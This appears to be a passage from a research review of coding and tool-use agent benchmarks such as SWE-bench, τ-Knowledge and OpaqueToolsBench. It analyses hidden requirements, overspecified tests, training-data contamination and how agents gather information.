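So the most valuable hidden fact in these tasks is the exact requirement. The hidden tests encode it, and the agent gets no feedback from them while it can still change its patch. This design is deliberate. Martinez and Franch (2026) note in *What's in a Benchmark?* that SWE-bench, unlike older program-repair benchmarks, does not supply a test or script that exposes the bug. They consider this more realistic because developers rarely have such a test when a bug report arrives. But it leaves the agent with the least feedback about the requirement. The agent can check a guess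 about the location by running the code, but it can check a guess about the requirement only against its own reading of the issue.

### When the requirement is out of reach

Some requirements are hard or even impossible to infer. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) estimated how often hidden tests are "overspecified", meaning that they reject correct fixes by enforcing details the task never states. Two AI judges scored each task, and the researchers flagged it if both scores reached a threshold. On tasks that people had already audited, this method caught 89% of the tasks with overspecified tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Across the full benchmarks, it flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% in Pro.

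The 30 best submissions to the Verified leaderboard resolved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the others. At these rates, the flagged tasks account for a little over 60% of all their failures. Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the overspecified requirements and regraded 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% passed. Some of those patches may still be wrong, since the model may have loosened some tests too far. Even so, details the agents were never given seem to account for a large part of the gap between the best agents and a perfect score on this benchmark.

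An earlier manual inspection found fewer such tasks. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review, reports that the developers of the repair system Agentless examined the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, and judged that 10% lacked necessary information, such as a required name or an exact string. The two figures don't conflict, because they come from different sets of tasks and different criteria. A test can also be too strict without making the task impossible, for instance if it accepts only one of two reasonable error messages and the agent happens to choose that one.

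Such tests also affect training. Suppose a hidden test requires a parameter name that nothing in the repository suggests, and one attempt in ten uses it by chance. Under Golubev and colleagues' formula, that attempt gets an advantage of 3, so training makes the name more likely and the model begins to store it in its weights. By removing tasks that required guessed identifiers, they made the scores fairer and also removed some of the pressure to memorize.

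Benchmark designers can also write the missing details into the prompt. SWE-bench Pro does this by adding a list of requirements and interfaces to each issue. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that this changes the task, because solving a problem from the original issue is different from solving it from a prepared specification. Each added requirement states a fact that was hidden, so the agent has less to infer. Pro's designers acknowledge that its tests can still reject valid solutions, and Aggarwal and Hu flag a larger share of tasks in Pro than in Verified.

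A vague prompt does not always create a hidden variable. *TestJack* (2026) audits coding benchmarks by looking for behaviour that the reference solution has and the agents' solutions lack. It classes a prompt as underspecified if the prompt omits a requirement and most models with passing attempts then skip that requirement. In the DeepSWE benchmark, 29 of the 113 tasks have such prompts. One of these prompts allows two readings of what a program should report about its initial scroll position. All 30 attempts chose a different reading from the reference solution, yet all passed the official tests, because those tests check the initial state only with automatic scrolling on, when both readings give the same result.

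In that task, the right reading matters to a user but doesn't affect the reward, so training doesn't encourage the agent to work it out. Weak tests have the same effect on a larger scale. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) cites two audits of SWE-bench in which a large share of the apparently solved tasks either leaked the solution or had tests too weak to distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones. Removing those tasks cut resolve rates by more than half.

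### How much of the requirement can agents infer?

The experiments with perfect signals measured how much the facts would help an agent, so Li and colleagues ran a two-stage version to test whether an agent could find them. A stronger model had 50 steps to work out one of the five signals from the repository and the issue, without access to the original fix or its tests. A weaker model then had 70 steps to solve the task with that signal in its prompt. GPT-5 found signals for GPT-4o on Verified, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found them for GPT-5 on the other benchmarks. The table gives the gain over the weaker model working alone, in percentage points, on 100 random tasks from each benchmark.

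| Benchmark | Regression test | Edit location | API usage | Execution context | Reproduction test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 4 | 12 | 8 | 14 | 26 |
| Live | 4 | 8 | 14 | 14 | 24 |
| Pro (Python) | 2 | 6 | 11 | 9 | 28 |
| Pro (Go) | 2 | 6 | 12 | 10 | 19 |

The reproduction test again ranks first and the regression test last. With a reproduction test written by the stronger model, the weaker model did better than the stronger model working alone. In every benchmark and run, it also solved more than four tasks that neither model had solved by itself. Since the stronger model never saw the hidden tests, it must have worked out a useful part of the requirement from the issue and the code.

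Most of the benefit depends on the stronger model's ability, though. When the weaker model did both stages on SWE-bench-Live, its success rose by at most 4%. Asking an agent to write down the requirement before the repair therefore adds little if the agent doesn't understand it well.

Li and colleagues also compared what the agents found against the perfect signals. A reasoning model graded the tests, and people checked its grades. Only 20.5% of the reproduction attempts were complete, and some agents could not work out how to run the project. So an incomplete test can still add 19 to 28 points, presumably because many tasks depend on one or two cases that the test does cover. How far an agent can rely on the tests it writes is a separate problem, because a patch based on a misreading of the issue will pass a test based on the same misreading.

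The agent can use the perfect reproduction test both to learn what the code must do and to check its work after every edit. When the researchers replaced the tests with a prose summary, success fell by only 4%. Most of the value therefore seems to come from knowing the requirement, and comparatively little from running the exact tests repeatedly.

This finding is encouraging for capable agents, because they can infer a requirement from an issue, the documentation and the behavior of similar functions, without seeing the hidden tests. But it doesn't show that they can infer the whole requirement this way, since the summary came from the tests and could include details found nowhere else. The finding also suggests that this inference is mostly interpretation. The agent reads, forms a view of what the maintainers want, and writes code to match. Unlike the bandit player, who could try an arm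 and see the reward, the agent can't find out what the maintainers think by running a command in the repository.

### Do studies of failure support the list?

Agents also fail for reasons other than missing facts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, read the records of 150 Verified issues that at least one of three systems had failed to solve. All three systems used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agentless followed a fixed sequence of stages, while the other two chose their own next steps. The researchers sorted the failures into three phases: finding the fault, repairing it, and checking and revising the repair.

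The fixed pipeline tended to fail early, often because it picked the wrong location. This supports including location on the list and suggests why knowing it may help less when an agent can keep looking. The other two systems more often got stuck later, repeating similar steps during the repair. The study also includes failures to reproduce the bug, which fits the high value of a reproduction test.

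The most common underlying cause, however, was flawed reasoning that led the agent to persist with a bad plan. An agent can fail this way even when its history contains all the evidence it needs. Liu and colleagues tested a remedy in which a second agent reviewed the first one's work and corrected its course. The pair solved 24 of 108 issues that the first agent had failed alone. Some of these might have been solved on an ordinary second attempt, but the result suggests that in a good share of failures the agent misused information that was available to it.

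The study also offers indirect evidence about how the prompt affects success. Success was highest on the shortest issues, fell as descriptions approached 500 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and rose again on longer ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that short issues tend to describe simple bugs, while the longest contain error logs, code and explicit steps that lead the agent to a solution. If they are right, a long report helps because it states facts that the agent would otherwise have to find.

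These failures and the design of *ORACLE-SWE* limit what its results can show about training. The gains from perfect signals are upper bounds, because the agent is given each fact in a convenient format and told to trust it. An agent that has to find the same fact spends steps searching and can't be sure the fact is right. Li and colleagues also describe their five categories as partly subjective. And the gains depend on the model, because a stronger one will find more of these facts by itself and gain less from being told them.

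The ranking may not hold for other kinds of coding work either. SWE-bench-style tasks start from an issue that someone wrote for colleagues who already knew the project, so a lot is left unsaid. Programming-contest problems usually come with complete requirements, so the difficulty is in solving them. When the task is to make code faster, the agent can learn most of what its final score will depend on by timing its own program. A coding assistant working with a user can find out what is required by asking.

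## How much can a model know about a repository before it looks?

A model may have little uncertainty about a fact even when the prompt doesn't specify it. Before reinforcement learning, developers pretrain the model to predict large amounts of text, including public code. What it retains shapes its belief p(z | x) before it acts. In the earlier example of a bug with two possible causes, a model that was already confident enough of one cause gained nothing from a single check.

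The model may remember the fix itself. It may remember only the project, and so recall the relevant directory when a bug report mentions Django's forms. Or it may remember neither and rely on a general sense of how programmers organize code. All three leave less to find out during the task, but only the general sense still helps with a company's private code. Epoch AI, a research organization, describes SWE-bench Verified as mostly simple bugs in a few well-known repositories and questions whether its results carry over to closed-source projects.

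Fixes get into the training data because pretraining datasets usually contain recent copies of repositories, while a SWE-bench task gives the agent the repository as it was before the fix. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for this overlap in The Stack v2, a large public dataset of code with a cutoff of September 2023. The dataset contained all 12 repositories in SWE-bench Verified and 79% of the fixes. Across six bug-fixing benchmarks, the share of fixes it contained ranged from 62% to 79%.

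Researchers call this overlap "contamination" and usually worry that it inflates benchmark scores. In training, it also removes hidden variation, because a model that already knows the answer can earn the reward without inferring anything.

### Naming the faulty file from the issue alone

One way to measure what a model already knows about a repository is to test it without showing it the files. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models only the project's name and the issue text, and asked each for the path of one file that needed changing. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of a file changed in the original fix. Accuracy on SWE-bench Verified tasks ranged from 60% to 76%, with OpenAI's o3 scoring highest, although the repositories average about 760 Python files.

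In 27% of the Verified issues, a file path or an import statement gave the answer away. On the remaining issues, o3 was still right 70% of the time. On 245 tasks from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and PyTorch, the models were right only about half the time, with no issues excluded.

The models did almost as well (57% to 71%) on 200 SWE-bench tasks from outside Verified, so Verified's screening for clarity can't explain much of the difference, though it might make the files easier to guess. They did worse on newer issues from the same 12 projects, but the paper's figures conflict: 50% to 68% in the text and 43% to 59% in the chart. If the chart is right, the newer issues were about as hard as those from other projects. The advantage on SWE-bench would then come mostly from familiarity with those particular issues, and less from knowing the 12 projects unusually well.

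In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) ran a similar test with two Claude models and added a version that also gave the model a list of the repository's files. They compared Verified with 500 issues from BeetleBox, a dataset from other open-source projects, and with issues from 2025 in SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new tasks. The table gives the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in percent.

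| Tasks | At least one correct file, issue only | All correct files, issue only | At least one, with file list | All, with file list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 72.8 | 65.0 | 83.6 | 76.0 |
| BeetleBox | 43.0 | 12.2 | 68.6 | 21.0 |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 34.9 | 17.4 | 87.2 | 43.1 |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 34.0 | 12.0 | 74.0 | 28.0 |

The rate of finding every file a fix changes is 65% on Verified and 12.2% on BeetleBox, but this gap probably exaggerates the role of memory. The gap in finding at least one of the files is smaller, 72.8% against 43%, though still large. The two measures are the same when a fix changes only one file. They are close on Verified and far apart on BeetleBox, so BeetleBox fixes must often span several files, which makes a complete answer harder for any model.

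The model found a correct file for about a third of the 2025 issues, so Prathifkumar and colleagues go too far in calling the task logically impossible with so little context. They accept that the model can sometimes succeed by chance, because the issue mentions the file, or because the file's name suggests its contents. Perhaps half of the model's successes on Verified therefore don't depend on memory of the particular task, although the benchmarks differ too much for a precise estimate.

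Giving the model the file list raised its success at finding at least one file from 34.9% to 87.2% on the January issues, slightly above its score on Verified. Fixes that change several files offer more chances to be right, but the size of the jump suggests that much of what the model remembered about Verified was path names, which an agent can get with one quick command.

Models can remember a repository's code as well as its file paths. Liang and colleagues removed from each file the functions that the original fix had changed, and asked models to restore them from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in the answer also appeared in the real code. For Claude 4 Opus, this overlap was 35% on Verified, 18% on newer issues from the same projects and 14% on other popular projects. Two correct solutions normally overlap somewhat, so the difference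 between the sets of tasks is better evidence of memory than the overlap itself.

In a last test, Claude 4 Opus received only the lines just before a changed passage. It reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 32% of Verified tasks. This test had no comparison with newer tasks, and a passage can be as short as one predictable line.

### Fixes the model could have seen

Developers of closed models rarely disclose their training data. BenchChecker therefore estimates whether a model has seen a fix from its text output and the project's public history. It first tests whether the repository was in the training data. It takes code that recurs within the repository, cuts it off just before a rare word, and asks the model to continue. Suppose a model guesses such words 10% of the time in repositories it has never seen. Six or more correct answers out of 20 would then happen by luck only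 about 1% of the time. (The real test gives more weight to words that are harder to guess.)

In the second step, BenchChecker checks, without using the model, whether the fix or equivalent code was still in the repository at the model's training cutoff. If a task is flagged, the model probably had a chance to see its fix, though it may not have memorized it. On Verified, with an open model whose training data is public, the method caught 98% of the fixes in that data and wrongly flagged 9% of the others.

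Wu and colleagues then applied it to the best leaderboard submission built on each model. They compared each submission's resolve rate on all 500 Verified tasks with its rate on the unflagged ones. Subtracting the unflagged counts from the totals gives the rate on flagged tasks.

| Model | Resolved among flagged tasks | Resolved among unflagged tasks | Relative drop from the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
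| GPT-4 (2023) | 25.8% | 12.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 52.0% | 33.3% | 29.4% |
| Claude 3.5 (2024) | 67.1% | 51.8% | 17.6% |
| Claude 4 (2025) | 80.4% | 70.1% | 8.7% |
| Doubao-Seed (2025) | 81.0% | 74.7% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 74.9% | 64.4% | 10.3% |

Wu and colleagues interpret the shrinking drop as a sign that newer models generalize better, but part of the shrinkage comes from dividing by a higher success rate. The gap between flagged and unflagged tasks was about 13 percentage points for GPT-4 and still about 10 for GPT-5. Wu and colleagues also report relative drops of more than 20% on tasks that would take a programmer one to four hours, but there are only 42 of those. Doubao-Seed solved 19 of the 42 (45%) and 9 of the 25 unflagged ones (36%), and one more or one fewer success among those 25 would change the second rate by four points.

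Even where the difference is large, memory may not explain all of it. A fix that survives for years may be simpler than one that later programmers rewrote, so flagged tasks could be easier for any model. The difference could also understate the effect of memory, because BenchChecker can't detect that a model has read a discussion of the bug, and some unflagged tasks may therefore be familiar too.

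A model that has seen a fix won't necessarily use it. In 16 of the 30 flagged tasks that all ten leading submissions failed, the agent looked in the wrong place. One Django task needed a one-line change to a function that returns a time zone's name, but the model edited a different time-zone function in the database code. It may have memorized the right line, but nothing in the issue pointed to the function that needed it.

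The submissions also consistently solved 61 unflagged tasks, and in 21 of these the issue contained a hint at the solution. In one, a user of the web framework Flask suggests raising a `ValueError` when a component has an empty name. The fix does exactly that, and a model needs no memory of Flask to follow the suggestion.

### Giving the repository new names

These comparisons all use different groups of tasks, so differences in difficulty can affect the results. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks the same and changed how the repository looks, using a system called SchrodingerRepo.

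The first experiment tested recall. Human experts split each Verified issue into pieces, ordered from broad to specific, and revealed them to a model over several rounds. The model started with the task's identifier and a few pieces of the issue, and never saw the repository, the fix or the tests. After each round, the experts checked whether its answer contained correct details about the task that the prompt had not yet supplied. They graded these details by whether the model had recalled the affected files or functions, the logic of the repair, or the actual patch or tests.

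Every model showed clear evidence of recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled details of the patch or tests. The 65% figure includes file and function names, which a model can sometimes guess, though exact patch details are harder to guess. Without a comparison on issues newer than the models, it's hard to say how often the experts mistook a good guess for a memory.

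SchrodingerRepo changes a task in four ways:

- **Issue text.** One language model rewords the issue and another checks that no requirement has gone missing.
- **Names.** The system replaces the repository's own file, module, class and function names, and leaves Python's built-in names and outside libraries alone. Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and `Query` then becomes `Ledger` wherever it occurs. A translator converts everything the agent reads into the new names, and converts its commands back before they run.
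- **Order.** The system shuffles functions and classes within a file, as far as their dependencies allow.
- **Implementation.** A language model rewrites the code near the bug so that it looks different and behaves the same, bug included.

Chen and colleagues ran the tests on each reordered or rewritten repository to check that it still posed the same task. They kept a version only if every pass-to-pass test still passed and the fail-to-pass tests still failed. Renaming didn't need this check because the real code underneath did not change. People also inspected 100 random tasks for each kind of change, and an engineer reviewed the reworded issues. To save computation, the researchers reordered and rewrote only code connected to the original fix.

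The agents ran in a simple scaffold with a limit of 250 actions. The researchers made three differently disguised versions of each task and averaged the results.

| Model | Success, original | Success, renamed only | Success, all four changes | Actions, original | Actions, all four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 20.5 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 11.3 | 19.8 |
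| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 46.2 | 99.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% | 51.0 | 92.4 |

Success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The largest drop, Gemini's, was measured on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Renaming caused most of the drop. Rewording the issue made no difference to the two GPT models and lowered DeepSeek's success rate by 2.0 points, while reordering and rewriting each lowered success rates by 0.8 to 3.4 points.

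Most of the additional actions were spent exploring the repository. Navigating, searching, reading and running small pieces of code to see what they do made up 81.6% of the increase for GPT-5.4-mini and 83.6% for DeepSeek, and editing and testing made up the rest. GPT-5.4-mini mostly read and searched more, while DeepSeek used almost a third of its extra actions to run code. DeepSeek also kept more of its original success rate. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its habit of exploring, which may be right, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish it.

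In one Django task, for example, the bug is that Django overwrites a user's own `get_FOO_display` method with an automatic one. In the original repository, the agent searched for that name in the directory of database models, opened the file that installs the method, and saw that a check was missing. In the disguised version, the file was under `storage_engine/object_models/entries` and the method had a name like `render_FOO_label`. The agent listed files, searched widely, and read tests and configuration before submitting the same patch. It took 217 actions, compared with 37 in the original repository.

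The theory of the value of information predicts this sort of behaviour. The agent can still find all the same facts, but the disguise makes some of its stored knowledge useless, so look-ups it could previously skip become worth making.

### Lost memory or a harder search?

New names might also make tasks harder for an agent that remembered nothing, because programmers choose names to help readers, and a substitute can be a worse clue to what the code does. To test this, Chen and colleagues used 110 issues newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model's success rate was 17.27% both with and without the changes, and they conclude that the changes don't make tasks harder.

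The test is too small to firmly support that conclusion. The success rate means the model solved about 19 tasks. On Verified, the changes reduced the same model's successes by about a quarter. The same drop here would be fewer than five tasks, which random variation could easily hide.

The number of actions, which is more informative, rose by 8% on the new issues and by 76% on Verified. If unfamiliar names by themselves made searching much harder, the two increases should have been closer together. This is good evidence that memory matters, although the model failed most of the new tasks either way, and the length of a failed attempt may be a poor measure of how hard the search was.

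The 8% also doesn't cleanly measure how much unfamiliar names hinder the model. A new issue can come from an old project, and Chen and colleagues found larger increases in popular, long-established repositories. The model may have known the layout of those projects without knowing the bug. A cleaner test would use code written entirely after the model's training, with and without the new names.

Renaming also removes the benefit of ordinary expertise. A programmer with years of Django experience would struggle in the renamed version too, even though relying on that experience isn't cheating. The difference between expertise and a remembered answer is important for a benchmark, but it matters much less for the incentive to look things up during training, because either one can make the look-up unnecessary.

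### What would renaming change in training?

Chen and colleagues used disguised repositories only to evaluate finished models. None of the four studies trained a model on renamed or rewritten code, so how such code affects training is a prediction from the theory.

Suppose the trainers drew new file and directory names for every episode. The faulty file would have a different path each time the model returned to the same issue, so a remembered path would be wrong. The model would start without knowing the path, would need it to make a successful edit, and could find it by searching. Training would then reward finding the file over remembering where it is.

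The content of the fix would stay the same, however. In the Django task, a model could memorize the idea of checking for an existing method before installing the automatic one, and use the episode only to find where the check goes. It could also recognize the project despite the changes. The agent in that example spent some of its extra steps confirming that the new names matched Django's original display method. An agent that identifies the project infers something from evidence, but it can then recall the rest, much as Demski's language model locates a task it already knows.

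Renaming would therefore mostly hide the location, and Li and colleagues found that telling an agent the location helps far less than telling it the exact requirement. To make the requirement vary, trainers would have to change what the hidden tests accept. For example, two copies of a task might require different parameter names, with the neighbouring code in each showing which convention to follow. SchrodingerRepo can't do this because it keeps only versions on which the tests give the same results.

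Disguised repositories would also need longer episodes. DeepSeek averaged about 100 actions per disguised task. Under Golubev and colleagues' initial 40-turn limit and length penalty, many careful searches would run out of turns and receive no reward. Training could then discourage the exploration that renaming was meant to reward.

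## What must an agent find out in tool-use and browsing tasks?

An agent that repairs software can find most of what it needs in the repository, but one that serves a bank's customers or searches for an obscure fact may need to learn what a database contains, how a tool works, or what another person wants. In tool-use tasks, the agent calls functions, for instance to fetch an order or cancel a card, and the scaffold returns each result. In browsing tasks, it uses search engines and web pages.

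A customer's record is hidden data. The agent doesn't know what the customer has ordered, but one look-up with the right identifier normally returns the whole list.

Tools can also have hidden behaviour, such as undocumented arguments, limits and failure conditions. A single call may reveal a missing argument through its error message, but the agent has to compare several calls to learn how reliable the tool is or which inputs it handles badly.

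The agent also has to find out what the user wants. Users usually answer only the question they are asked, and they may not mention the decisive fact until something prompts them.

### Would a fixed plan do as well?

The earlier comparison was between a policy that sees only the prompt and one that can use all feedback. For tools, it helps to add a policy in between. A fixed plan settles in advance which calls to make and in what order. It may copy a value from one result into the next call, and it uses everything it has gathered to choose its final action. If V_plan(x) is the best expected return of such a plan, then

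V_prompt(x) ≤ V_plan(x) ≤ V_feedback(x)

The first difference is the gain from looking things up at all, and the second is the gain from letting each result decide where to look next. If a task offers only the first gain, training on it can teach an information-gathering routine, which is much the same sequence of look-ups for every task.

In an invented example, a customer wants to return the shoes from their latest order. The agent finds the account by email address, lists the orders, opens the latest one and checks whether it has arrived. If it has, the agent files a return; otherwise, it cancels the order. The agent makes the same look-ups for every customer, even though the order number and final action differ, so a fixed plan does as well as any other policy.

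### Customers and company rules

The best-known tests of this kind belong to the τ-bench family, in which an agent handles customer-service requests and a second language model plays the customer. The original version has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an agent succeeds only if the company's database ends in exactly the right state and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires. Later versions hide more from the agent. For example, in the telecom domain of τ²-bench, the customer also has tools, as in technical support (*MUA-RL*, 2025). A related benchmark, UserBench, reveals the user's preferences gradually, according to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026).

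*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) adds a banking domain, τ-Banking, that combines all three kinds of hidden fact. The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only as function signatures in a collection of 698 documents, and the agent must find a tool's name there before using it. The average task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls.

What a model learned in training is little help, because language models and human editors invented the bank's products and rules for the benchmark. Agents without access to the documents succeeded about 2% of the time, and only because two of the 97 tasks check that an agent doesn't make up an answer. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, models could often name the faulty file from the issue text alone.

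Each simulated customer follows rules that depend on what the agent does. In one example from Shi and colleagues, the customer reveals that a debit card was in a jacket pocket all along, but only after the agent has frozen all three cards. The agent could not learn this by asking questions at the start, and it has to change its plan when it hears it, so V_feedback is higher than V_plan here.

In other tasks, the difficulty comes from how the rules interact. One customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending, so the order matters, but many agents handle the requests in the order the customer made them. An agent that always read every relevant policy before changing anything could avoid this mistake with a fixed plan.

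When Shi and colleagues released the benchmark in March 2026, the best agent, GPT-5.2, solved 25.5% of tasks. Putting the necessary documents directly into the prompt raised the average success rate of the six model settings they tested to 32%, up from 17% to 19% depending on the search method. Finding the documents was therefore an obstacle, but agents that had them still failed most of the time. The coding agents in *ORACLE-SWE* did far better once they had every missing fact, though those facts included large parts of the fix.

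Shi and colleagues attribute about 23% of failures to inefficient search and unwarranted assumptions. In one task, the customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus, and many agents assume the customer means credit cards without checking the other accounts or asking. In about 4% of failures, the agent trusted the customer too much. For instance, a customer claims that the bank has approved all their disputes, and the agent pays out the credits even though the system has just reported that one is still under review. These percentages are rough because language models wrote the explanations of the failures.

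Scores have risen since then. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports in *τ-knowledge* that GPT-5.5 scores 37.4% and solves 20.6% of tasks in all four attempts. Artificial Analysis, an evaluation company, reports its own runs in *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, where Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. Because the two companies ran their tests separately, the difference between their results doesn't reliably measure progress. Even the higher scores are well below the 80% or more that Sierra reports for leading models on the older airline, retail and telecom tasks.

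Sierra also reports that the weakest agents search once at the start and work with whatever they found, while the strongest search again when the conversation brings up something new, such as a customer's medical emergency that may call for a different procedure. The strongest agents don't search more overall. GPT-5.5 made 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2. This is consistent with better agents using results to guide their searches and weaker ones following a fixed plan. But Sierra doesn't report how often each pattern occurs, and the models differ in many other ways, so the stronger agents' extra success may have other causes.

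### When the customer leaves something out

Simulated customers are usually cooperative and clear. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made them harder to understand by randomly replacing sentences in their replies with the word "inaudible", without changing what the customers knew or wanted. The customer model still saw its own full replies, so it responded as if the agent had received them in full.

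With about 40% of the sentences missing, the score of an untrained model with 4 billion weights fell from 46.7% to 32.0% on the retail tasks of τ²-bench and from 77.3% to 69.0% on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks.

When Bao and colleagues told the agent on ToolWOZ that replies might be incomplete, it asked again five times as often after a reply with a gap, but its success rate rose by only 1.9 points. They also went back to 150 places in recorded conversations where a needed detail seemed to have disappeared, and continued each conversation in different ways. A single request at the right moment recovered far more than asking whenever anything was missing.

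Many of the lost sentences presumably contained nothing the task needed, so asking for them again had no value. The agents were also bad at recognizing what they lacked. They marked as missing about half of the details they had already received, and when told which fields were missing, they did not act on it. These were small models, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, so leading models may well do better.

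All of this evidence depends on simulated people. Shi and colleagues had two annotators read 194 conversations and found only four in which the simulated customer made an error that could have prevented success. This shows that the simulator follows its script, but real people may behave differently. *Lost in Simulation* argues that simulated users are unreliable proxies for human ones, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) has people play the customer on τ-bench to measure how their behaviour differs from the simulator's.

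### Tools that nobody has documented

Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, tested whether agents can learn what a tool does by using it. They call such tools opaque, and distinguish tools that someone could describe but hasn't from tools too complex to describe fully, such as search engines. They withheld the documentation in three environments:

- **Function calling.** There are 150 simple requests, such as fetching the weather, with two to four functions each. Generic names like "function_1" replace the real ones. In the hardest setting the agent gets nothing else, and in two easier ones it also gets either the real description or the parameter names. The names change from task to task, so knowledge of one task's tools doesn't carry over.
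- **Chess.** The agent can't choose moves itself. On each turn it picks a tool, and the tool plays a move. In one set, each of four tools plays strongly in one phase of the game and makes random legal moves in the others. In the other set, three tools play at different strengths, with ratings of 1200, 1800 and 2400.
- **Search.** The agent answers hard research questions with nine search tools that have generic names and each cover a different part of a fixed document collection. A second version adds a tool that covers the whole collection.

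The agents were GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The paper's method, ToolObserver, lets an agent attempt tasks with whatever documentation exists, if any. An editor model then reads the record and rewrites the tool descriptions, and the agent tries again. In chess and search, where the tools stay the same, the agent practises on separate training tasks for three rounds, and the editor also receives the correct answers or a chess program's evaluation of the position. In function calling, the agent practises on the test task itself for up to ten rounds, and the editor does not receive the answer.

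Hallinan and colleagues compared this with two existing methods. Play2Prompt tests each tool separately on invented queries before the real task begins. EasyTool condenses the existing documentation without running the tools, but here that documentation contains little information.

In function calling with generic names only, GPT-5 solved 80% of tasks with ToolObserver and 44% with Play2Prompt, which also used 7.5 times as many tokens for exploration. When the agent had descriptions but no parameter names, it initially solved no tasks because it kept calling the functions without arguments. ToolObserver raised this to 86%, compared with 95% with full documentation. The initial score of zero may partly reflect the interface, rather than only a failure to learn from errors, because a call has to match the tool's listed parameters and that list was empty.

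The table shows the results for the other two environments. The chess figures are the percentage of times the agent picked the best tool, and the search figures are the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

| Tools and agent | Full documentation | Opaque | ToolObserver | Play2Prompt | EasyTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess phases, GPT-5 | 64.4 | 23.5 | 40.1 | 35.8 | 23.2 |
| Chess phases, GPT-5-mini | 52.8 | 24.9 | 32.1 | 19.5 | 25.8 |
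| Chess strengths, GPT-5 | 100 | 24.9 | 29.1 | 0.25 | 24.9 |
| Chess strengths, GPT-5-mini | 100 | 25.7 | 28.4 | 22.7 | 25.5 |
| Nine search tools, GPT-5 | 22.5 | 18.1 | 21.9 | 17.9 | 18.9 |
| Nine search tools, GPT-5-mini | 9.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Nine plus general search, GPT-5 | 27.8 | 21.8 | 22.1 | 15.8 | 17.1 |
| Nine plus general search, GPT-5-mini | 12.6 | 9.7 | 12.8 | 5.6 | 8.2 |

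ToolObserver usually outperforms the other two methods, but some of these results are weak. An agent that picked one of the three chess strengths at random would choose the best a third of the time, and no method chose it that often. GPT-5's chess rating did rise from 1572 to 1756 with ToolObserver, so it may have avoided the weakest tool more often. With full documentation, its rating reached 2341.

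ToolObserver's descriptions of the chess tools are also partly wrong. Its description of the opening specialist recommends the tool for endgames, where it plays random moves. Hallinan and colleagues nevertheless say the method captures when to use each tool, citing its description of the middlegame specialist. For the three tools that differ only in strength, the descriptions include differences in style that don't exist, and call the weakest tool excellent at spotting decisive captures.

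The feedback is a likely cause. During exploration, the agent played ten moves from each starting position, and a chess program then evaluated the final position. That evaluation also depends on the opponent's replies and any other tools the agent used, so the editor can't easily tell which tool helped.

In search, GPT-5 with nine tools improved from 18.1% to 21.9% while its calls per question fell from 10.0 to 6.3. With the general search tool added, it gained only 0.3 of a possible 6.0 points, about two of the 747 questions. Hallinan and colleagues call this gain a significant portion of the gap, but chance could easily produce it.

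In ToolObserver, knowledge of a tool's behaviour builds up over several attempts, and a separate model writes it down between them. ToolObserver therefore doesn't show that an agent can identify a tool's behaviour within one episode. The process is closer to an RL² trial than to a single episode, except that the memory carried between attempts is text.

Whether a fixed plan is enough depends on the tool. If a function's error message names the missing argument, calling the function, reading the error and adding the argument works every time. With the four chess specialists, a fixed plan could test every tool several times in every phase and then use the best one in each, but an agent that adapts needs fewer trials. Once it has good evidence that one tool is the opening specialist, it can stop testing that tool in the other phases.

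### When conditions change partway through

A tool's behaviour can also change during a task, so what the agent learned earlier may no longer be true. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) creates such changes in a small grid game. The agent must collect three pieces of a key and leave through a door. It sees only the 25 squares around it, and may see some of them incorrectly. It can use energy to widen its view or to find out what is on unresolved squares nearby. Some tiles follow a rule that the game doesn't disclose. Conditions such as how reliably the agent moves can shift every 25 steps, the agent jumps to another square every 50 steps, and at step 100 its actions become less reliable or use more energy.

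Success rates over 50 games per grid size, in percent, were:

| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
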